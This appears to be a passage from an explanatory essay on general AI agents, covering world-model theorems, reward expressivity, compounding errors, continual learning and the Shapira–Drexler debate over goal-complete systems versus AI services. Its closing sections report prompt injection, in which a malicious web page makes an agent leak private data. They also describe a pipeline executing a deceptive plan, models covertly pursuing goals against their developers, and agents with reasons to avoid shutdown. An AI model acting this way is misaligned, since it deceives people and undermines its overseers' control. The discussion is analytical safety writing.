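An agent is competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the *failure rate*. If a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

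Now let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues' method produces an estimate, P̂, from the agent's choices alone, and its error has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table gives this limit when P is 0.5.

| Goal depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
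| 501 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Depth, the number of subgoals in a goal, matters more than a low failure rate. An agent with only a tenth of a perfect agent's chance of success must still contain an accurate world model if it maintains that rate over thousands of subgoals. For rare events, the possible error is much larger relative to the probability. When an event has a probability of 0.01 and the depth is 51, even a perfect agent's choices reveal the probability only to within 0.02, so the agent could treat a 1% danger as impossible.

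The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. Its goal is to press a left or right button and then push the door ten times. Pressing left succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and pressing right succeeds if it opens more than *r* times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the more likely result, and its button press shows which one it chose.

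When *r* is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times, so a perfect robot presses the right button. When *r* is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times, so the robot presses the left button. An observer who sees only this change of button can infer that the door opens roughly 65% to 74% of the time. More pushes narrow the range.

A less competent robot's choices reveal less. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the worse bet when *r* is 6 or 7, because that bet is still more than half as likely to succeed as the better one. It must choose the better bet when *r* is 5 or 8, because the worse one is then less than a fifth as likely to succeed. The switch must therefore still happen near 7.

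The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. Such an agent should push a door if pushing works more often than pulling, whether pushing works 99% of the time or 2%. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on one-step goals can reveal nothing about these probabilities. To pursue longer goals, an agent must compare uncertain routes, which requires knowing how likely each step is to work.

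They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would work. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a general agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but, as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and see this as a reason to build explicit world models. The theorem supports the conclusion better than the recommendation, because if ordinary training ever produces a general agent, that agent will contain a world model whether or not anyone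 designed one.

Some researchers are nevertheless building world models for language model agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) argues that research on these agents has focused almost entirely on choosing actions. It trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond, then either keeps the world model separate from the agent or combines the two.

The assumption that the agent sees everything is a bigger limitation, because no real-world agent does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and sometimes act at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent can get half the best possible score on every bet by flipping a coin.

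Cifuentes admits that this result is odd. It applies even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, because the goals refer to the true state of the world, and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that always observes the same thing could be perfect while knowing nothing about its surroundings.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a more modest result, which requires good performance only on average and seems closer to real agents. An agent that sees only part of the state can do well only if its memory distinguishes between histories that lead to different futures. But the agent has to know only the distinctions that its goals test, and observers can't in general recover the full workings of the environment.

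An agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to cope with new goals. For example, an agent running a shop may know that the street is noisy whenever the shop is busy, without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a stable environment without this causal knowledge. But if roadworks start outside, the agent may take the noise as a sign that the shop is busy and order too much stock.

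No current system meets the theorem's standard of competence outside small, closed environments. The best models write accurate world models for puzzle games with fixed rules, but do much worse when they have to map an office for a drone or predict what customers will buy. However, a useful world model doesn't have to cover everything in detail. To get groceries delivered, for example, an agent needs to know when the shop closes but not how easily tomatoes bruise. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that different models can represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction.

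### Telling the system which outcomes are better

An evaluation function has to turn the goal into scores. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that this is always possible, an idea called the *reward hypothesis*. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals can't be captured by a reward that depends only on the current state and action, as rewards normally do. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The agent may choose any of the four directions, but no reward based only on its position and move makes those four policies better than all the others.

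A smaller example shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and its goal is to press different colours in the two rooms. Two policies are good (red then blue, and blue then red) and two are bad (red in both, and blue in both). Each of the four buttons has its own reward. The two good policies together use every button once, as do the two bad ones, so both pairs earn the same total. If each good policy earns 10, the bad ones also total 20, so at least one of them earns 10 or more, which is at least as much as a good policy.

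This particular problem disappears if the state includes the last button the agent pressed, because the reward can then depend on it. Another solution is to use several reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some combination of them can always single out a chosen set of deterministic policies. Some failures are harmless. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one in which the good and bad policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches.

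Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward function for a task or determines that none exists. More importantly for general agents, they show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write the reward function in advance.

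Sentences have the opposite weakness, in that most of them leave a lot open. "Always move in the same direction" is easy to say and works on any grid, but "Get these groceries to my door by six" doesn't specify the most the user will pay, which substitutes are acceptable or whether a late delivery is better than none. Most users couldn't put numbers on these preferences either. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier paper on how hard it is to assign a number to how bad it is to scuff a wall or drop a clean fork.

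Language models fill these gaps well for common errands because their training text contains a lot about what people want. They are less reliable when the standard is unwritten, as with the invoices that agents sent to strangers. A search also needs to score unfinished work. For example, an agent has to judge whether it is better to have a half-built website or an empty one and more money in the bank. Max H allows the evaluation function to be a formula, a network trained on human scores, or a person. A formula requires numbers that few users have, and a person is too slow to score thousands of states.

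### Five hundred steps

Even a good plan can fail in execution. If every step has to succeed and the agent never recovers from a mistake, its chance of finishing is the reliability of a single step, p, raised to the power of the number of steps:

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 61% of the time. To finish half the time, it needs to get about 99.86% of its steps right.

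People don't work this reliably either. They mistype addresses and take wrong turns, but they usually notice and put things right. If an agent repairs a fraction q of its errors, only the rest count against it:

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))ⁿ

| Errors repaired | 99% of steps right | 99.9% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 61% |
| Half | 8% | 78% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.5% |

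Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps as much as making 90% fewer, except that repairs add steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right makes about five errors in 500 steps. If each error takes ten extra steps to repair, the task grows to about 550 steps, and the chance of success for an agent that repairs 90% of its errors falls from 61% to 58%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Real errors tend to cluster, because one wrong belief can cause errors at many steps. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It gets 99% of steps right on average, but it finishes just over 50% of its 500-step tasks instead of 0.7%. But clustered errors are harder to repair, because an agent with a wrong belief will check its work against that belief.

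An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Max H's world model can take in what happened after an action, and a gap between the prediction and the result is a sign that something went wrong. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to make this comparison in ARC-AGI-3's games. This comparison is less useful when a mistake produces the same visible result as the correct action. For example, an agent sees "message sent" whether it emails the right supplier or the wrong one.

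*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how well agents repair failed work. Its 120 tasks are based on 89 professional roles, and each task has five assignments that an agent must pass in order. In one version, a grader told the agent what was wrong with a failed submission and let it revise the work once. With this help, the share of completed assignments rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of models and harnesses. That gain is small given that the agents didn't have to find the errors themselves, and some of it presumably came from later assignments that a successful revision unlocked.

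### Exploring and remembering

An agent with an unfamiliar goal also has to learn how its environment works. The best models explore efficiently in ARC-AGI-3, at least when the harness preserves their reasoning, but an experiment there uses up only an action. In a business, it can take a week or lose a customer. The world-model theorem assumes that an agent can always return to any earlier state, which would make every mistake reversible. A real agent has to judge which experiments are too slow or risky, and ask someone or look up the answer instead.

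The system must then retain what it learns. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent needs memory if it works in more than one setting. For example, two office buildings might have identical corridors, with the exit on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent in the corridor can't tell which way to go from what it sees. To do nearly as well as possible in both buildings, it must remember something that differs between them, such as what the lobby looked like.

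A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so its memory of a task is limited to its *context window* (the text it can process at once) and any notes its harness saves. *Continual learning* means improving through experience without losing earlier abilities. An agent can do this by changing the weights, the saved notes or both.

*Continual Learning Exam* tested agents that could change only what their harness saved. Each task had five assignments, and later ones built on earlier ones, for example by reusing a tool, a client's preferences or a file the agent had produced. Even with a chance to revise, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 47.67% of assignments and all five in 23.3% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex completed 33.17% of assignments.

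These scores probably understate the quality of the work, because failing one assignment locks the rest of the task. An agent that passed 76% of the assignments it reached would complete about 47% of all assignments and finish about 25% of tasks. The scores also reflect ordinary skill as well as learning, since a strong model might pass the fifth assignment without having learned anything from the first four.

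*Learning on the Job* (2026) isolates learning better by comparing the same model with and without memory. After each episode, the system turned the feedback into short written rules and stored them. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 both started with the same success rates as their baselines without memory. Their success rates rose as the rules accumulated, while the baselines' stayed flat. Each model also beat its own baseline when it used rules the other had collected, so a company could replace its model without losing everything the old one had learned.

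Saving more notes doesn't always help an agent, because it has to decide which ones apply. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies agents that save written skills and must work out which tasks each skill suits. An agent that gets this wrong might use a trick for sorting problems on a problem about boundary conditions. In an example from *When Memories Get Good*, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that models will keep getting better at ignoring irrelevant notes.

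### Are notes enough?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that it was a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic expected a solution.

Patel drew his examples from using models at work. When he wrote an essay with a model's help, its suggestions became good only after several paragraphs of corrections, and it lost what it had learned from them when the session ended. A coding agent would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary of their conversation left out the reason for the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could simply give the model a set of edited examples at the start.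 The newsletter Interconnects similarly called the limitation "a systems problem rather than a learning problem" and said that better management of the model's context would solve it.

How much a system can learn from its context depends partly on how much experience fits there. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens (pieces of text or images) hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Eight months would take about 10 billion. If text and audio are enough, around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience. How much a system can learn this way therefore depends heavily on whether text and audio can capture a job's lessons.

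Changing the weights avoids this limit, and some evidence suggests it works better. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin et al., 2026), agents learned from a stream of situations that each occurred only once. Updating the weights helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting than keeping the experience in context. The system had to store old attempts and train on them repeatedly because each situation provided so little data. *CLaaS* tested this on a single adversarial task, so it may not hold for ordinary work.

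New training can damage old abilities. For example, learning to play games lowered SIMA 2's scores in mathematics and science. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, tries to prevent such losses by adding a separate "sleep" phase in which the model absorbs new facts. It describes released models as still largely static. NVIDIA describes a method between the two approaches, which compresses a long context into the weights while the model is in use. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through the weights may be closer than most people assume.

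*Position* (2026) goes further and argues that deployed agents should never stop learning. The agents would decide when and how to update, instead of waiting for their developers to retrain them periodically. This would suit changing environments, but it would also make testing harder, since an agent that a company approved in March might behave differently by June.

Notes are probably enough for much of what a new employee learns, such as which client hates phone calls or why the team rejected an obvious fix. Patel's complaints are mostly about this kind of knowledge. Notes are less suited to skills that are hard to put into words. People can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading a guide, and SIMA 2 needed further training to master an unfamiliar game.

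AI developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this would be pointless if a human-like learner were close, because such a system could learn those skills on the job. But companies also train people in common skills before they start work, which weakens the argument. It is stronger for rare goals, where an agent must rely on its general abilities and whatever it can learn along the way.

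## Will AI converge on systems that accept any goal?

Developers could combine planning, a world model and learning on the job in one system that accepts any goal, or keep building separate systems for separate jobs. Liron Shapira, who coined the term "goal-complete", predicts that general systems will win, as general-purpose chips did in electronics. Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that a large collection of limited systems could do anything a single general agent could. Both have been partly right. Many AI products now rely on a few general models, but companies surround those models with software that limits which goals they pursue.

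### Shapira's argument

Shapira reasons in three steps.

1. **General processors replaced special-purpose circuits.** In 1970 a video game needed its own circuits. Games, word processors and even toothbrushes later moved to general-purpose chips running software, because all of them turned out to need information processing.
2. **Goals resemble programs.** A program specifies what a general processor should compute, and a goal would specify what a general AI should bring about. Shapira regards today's tools as clumsy ways to steer the future, much as the tools of the pre-computer world were clumsy ways to process information.
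3. **AI will follow the same path.** Special-purpose AI will give way to an engine that takes any goal as input.

Shapira was answering people who dismissed the dangers of AI because of GPT-4's limits. Shapira thinks judging AI by the models of 2023 was the same mistake as looking at Breakout's circuit board in 1976 and concluding that no game machine would ever run more than one game.

### Did general processors really win?

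The history is broadly right, but general-purpose chips won as components inside other products, which need not be general themselves. A microwave oven's maker uses a general chip because it is cheap and easy to program, but fixes the program at the factory, so the owner can only use the oven to heat food. If AI follows this pattern, many products will contain a general model but accept only a few kinds of goal.

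Special-purpose hardware is also still used for jobs that repeat often enough. Bitcoin miners, for example, use chips that do a single calculation very efficiently. Shapira accepts this example and expects goal-complete AI to solve some problems by designing such hardware itself. AI agents also use a mix of chips. Their language models mostly run on graphics processors and similar chips, which do huge numbers of calculations in parallel, but Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* points out that ordinary processors are better for the agent's own code and its tools.

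A computer engineer who commented on Shapira's post instead attributed the general chip's success to logic gates being cheap and extremely reliable. A timer that runs as software takes many more steps than a dedicated circuit, but the extra steps do no harm if gates almost never fail. When components were worse, engineers kept their circuits short. AI models fail far more often than gates, so the engineer expected companies to keep general AI away from anything important and instead shrink the model to fit one task, restrict its inputs and freeze its weights. At work, the engineer had similarly chosen simple microcontrollers over a $5 Raspberry Pi computer, which would have been more powerful but less reliable.

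Shapira replied that general chips and dedicated circuits get their reliability from the same electronic parts, and saw no reason to expect an unreliable part in goal-complete AI. The engineer had also described a water heater whose designer added a thermal fuse in case the chip left the heating on, but Shapira thought the designer would have added the fuse to a simpler circuit too.

That answer works for water heaters, but Shapira conceded that the comparison would fail if some part specific to goal-complete AI were unreliable. The model itself is currently unreliable, since it makes mistakes, and even rare mistakes add up over a long task. The engineer's objection therefore explains well why companies still use narrow systems for critical controls. It is weaker as a forecast, because it applies less as models become more reliable.

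Shapira expects people to let a goal-complete AI drive a bus once it crashes less often than humans and narrower systems do. The engineer worried that nobody would be able to work out what had gone wrong after a crash, because the AI's reasoning at that moment would be too large and opaque to examine. A bus company might still choose a narrower system that drives slightly worse if it can find and fix that system's faults.

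### Are goals like programs?

The comparison between goals and programs is the weakest part of the argument. A processor can run an accounting program without any knowledge of accounting, because the programmer has already worked out the steps. An AI told to "do my accounts" has to find the steps itself, so it needs that knowledge. A small set of basic instructions is enough to make a processor general, whereas developers have to train a general AI on a great deal of the world and pay for more training wherever its skills fail to transfer.

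Because steering comes in degrees, small differences in ability also matter more than small differences in processor speed. A slow computer eventually produces the same result as a fast one, but a slightly worse negotiator may lose the contract for good. A general system can therefore accept a specialist's goal and still not pursue it well enough to replace the specialist.

As further support, Shapira points out that natural selection produced human brains, which can take on almost any goal. But Shapira also says that no other animal has this ability to the same degree. Wings are good evidence of convergence because insects, birds and bats evolved them separately. General goal pursuit evolved fully in only one species, which shows that it is possible and can be very useful, but not that competition usually produces it. Specialized animals can also succeed, as beavers have for millions of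 years by building dams.

### The economic case for a shared model

Costs provide a better reason to expect convergence. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay from 2023, imagines that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a company could spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The example gives these totals:

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
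|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever tasks can share most of the training cost. It also favours a few large companies, because few others can pay for the general model.

A general model costs more to run, however, so the essay predicts that companies will compress it for particular jobs. Translation may need only a small model, while a chief executive's work might benefit from a fully general one. If a small translation model costs $1 million to make and is one cent cheaper per document than the general model, it pays for itself after 100 million documents. A museum with 300 labels to translate would do better to use the general model. On this reasoning, companies will keep using specialised systems for the most common goals and will use general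 systems for rare ones.

### Drexler's alternative: many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS), in which general ability belongs to a collection of AI systems as a whole. Each service does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but would use it only to turn one text into another.

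The collection can also take on new kinds of task, because it includes services that develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One system interprets the request and asks about anything unclear. Others propose designs, build the scheduler and test it, and another monitors it in use. Drexler expected some services to coordinate the rest and give users a single, seamless interface. A user could therefore bring almost any goal to the collection, as they could to Shapira's engine, although the two differ behind the interface.

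Drexler argued mainly against the idea that progress must lead to a single self-improving agent that pursues open-ended goals. He thought such an agent would offer "no compelling value", because customers want specific tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no one service needs every skill. Separate services also have safety advantages, because engineers can test each one, limit the information it receives and have rival systems look for flaws in its proposals.

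He thought people would probably still build unsafe agents unless someone actively prevented it, and he saw no sharp line between those agents and safe services. He also singled out agents that maximise money as an especially difficult problem, seven years before Bottleneck Labs told seven models to make as much money as they could.

### Can separate services compete?

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that the arrangement would last.

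One reason is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it and draw on wide background knowledge. It is unclear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the reply. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once. If the resulting system could also learn new tasks quickly, it would be much closer to a general agent than to a service.

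Ngo expected commercial pressure to unify the services too. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep one. It could connect the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler answers the efficiency argument by pointing out that skills such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek have few direct links, so merging them gains little. That is plausible for specialist knowledge, but less so for reading instructions, making plans and noticing mistakes, which a chemist and a classicist both need. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo wrote that a single system's parts probably work together more efficiently, because training has fitted them to one another, but that a group of systems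 can reorganise itself more easily.

### What developers have built

Language models have confirmed part of each view. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but in his 2023 retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he acknowledged that one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his claim that a unified system would be too complex, and suggested that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw no good argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused ones.

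Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of increasingly capable services. Drexler's prediction matches how companies sell AI, but Shapira's picture fits the underlying technology better. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has played *Pokémon*, run a simulated software company and tried to sell web repairs without being retrained for each goal.

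The software around the models looks more like Drexler's collection. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) describes routers that send simple requests to cheaper models, and shared protocols that let agents use tools and interact with one another. It reports that groups of agents do better on work that can be done in parallel, while a single agent may do better on work that requires one continuous line of reasoning. Coordinating agents also adds expense, which can cancel out the savings from using smaller, specialized models.

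Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the network's parts. This is not the kind of specialisation Drexler meant, because training decides what each part does and nobody assigns it a job such as translation. Ngo had anticipated the problem with counting such parts as services. If any useful component is a service, so is each lobe of the human brain, and calling something a service tells us nothing about safety.

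The boundary between model and harness also keeps moving. Developers often build a modular system first because it needs less data and computing power, then train the model to do what some of the modules did, as happened with the planning scripts of 2023. They then build new modules for harder tasks, so modular systems may persist even if each module is temporary.

Robot control remains the clearest exception to convergence, because a separately trained model usually moves the joints. Faster chips might let large general models take over that job, but those models would still lack the movement data they need for training.

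The evidence favours convergence on general models for work on a computer, but not on products that accept every goal, because buyers also want low costs, predictable behaviour and limits on what can go wrong.

### Harmful goals and unsafe combinations

A system that accepts any goal also accepts harmful and badly specified ones. In *Steering systems*, Max H argues that solving part of the alignment problem could make this worse. If researchers learn to build systems that pursue exactly the outcome their users specify, specifying a bad outcome also becomes easy. A scoring rule that favours a universe full of tiny molecular squiggles is probably simpler to write than one that captures human values. Someone might supply a bad rule by accident, or just to see what happens, assuming they can stop the system in time.

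Building the system from safe parts doesn't solve the problem either. One service might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might carry out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Neither works towards anything over the long term. But if someone asks for a plan to cure cancer, the plan might include deceiving anyone likely to object, and the second service would carry out the deception one step at a time. The plan can cover decades even though the planner works for only an hour.

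Dividing the work does let a person or another AI read the plan and intervene before anything happens. Hyland and colleagues want designers to create many such opportunities by separating planning from execution and proposals from approval. For example, no single agent should be able to do all three of reading private data, reading untrusted web pages and sending messages to outsiders, because a malicious web page could instruct it to send the private data away. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that useful and dangerous abilities can be hard to separate, and that an agent coordinating all the others could become the powerful general system the design was meant to avoid. Reviewing every plan also takes time, and Ngo's argument about the chief executive applies equally to a reviewer who rarely finds anything wrong.

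AI companies also deliberately make products such as Claude Fable 5 less than goal-complete by training models to refuse some goals and adding safeguards outside the model. The underlying model is still just as general, and Anthropic also offers it with fewer safeguards as Claude Mythos 5. Anyone assessing misuse therefore has to consider who can use the model without those safeguards, as well as what the public product will do.

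### Accepting a goal and having one

Being able to pursue any goal is different from having a goal of one's own. A processor will run a tax program or a computer virus without preferring either. Drexler argues that AI can be similarly indifferent at any level of ability. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), he suggests that people expect otherwise because every earlier intelligence evolved biologically. Animals that didn't try to survive left few descendants, whereas developers select AI systems for how well they do their tasks. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he describes intelligence as a resource and argues that even superintelligent AI need not be "a willful being".

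Drexler also rejects the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model want rewards. Rewards guide training, but the finished model need not seek them. He cites language models as evidence that intelligence can emerge without goals, since a pretrained model can imitate people with all sorts of aims and only weakly favours any one of them.

This shows that a system can have one of the two properties without the other, but training can leave a system with persistent aims that nobody gave it, as it did with the CoinRun agent. Hyland and colleagues cite research in which advanced models were able to covertly pursue goals that conflicted with their developers' aims. Drexler himself called the evidence from language models "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate anyone can also act out a dangerous character.

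An agent with no aims of its own could also be dangerous if given the wrong assignment. Almost any long-term goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. For example, an agent told to keep a company profitable indefinitely can't do so once it has been shut down. Drexler proposes limiting the time and resources allowed for each goal. An agent translating a page gains nothing by surviving after the page is finished.
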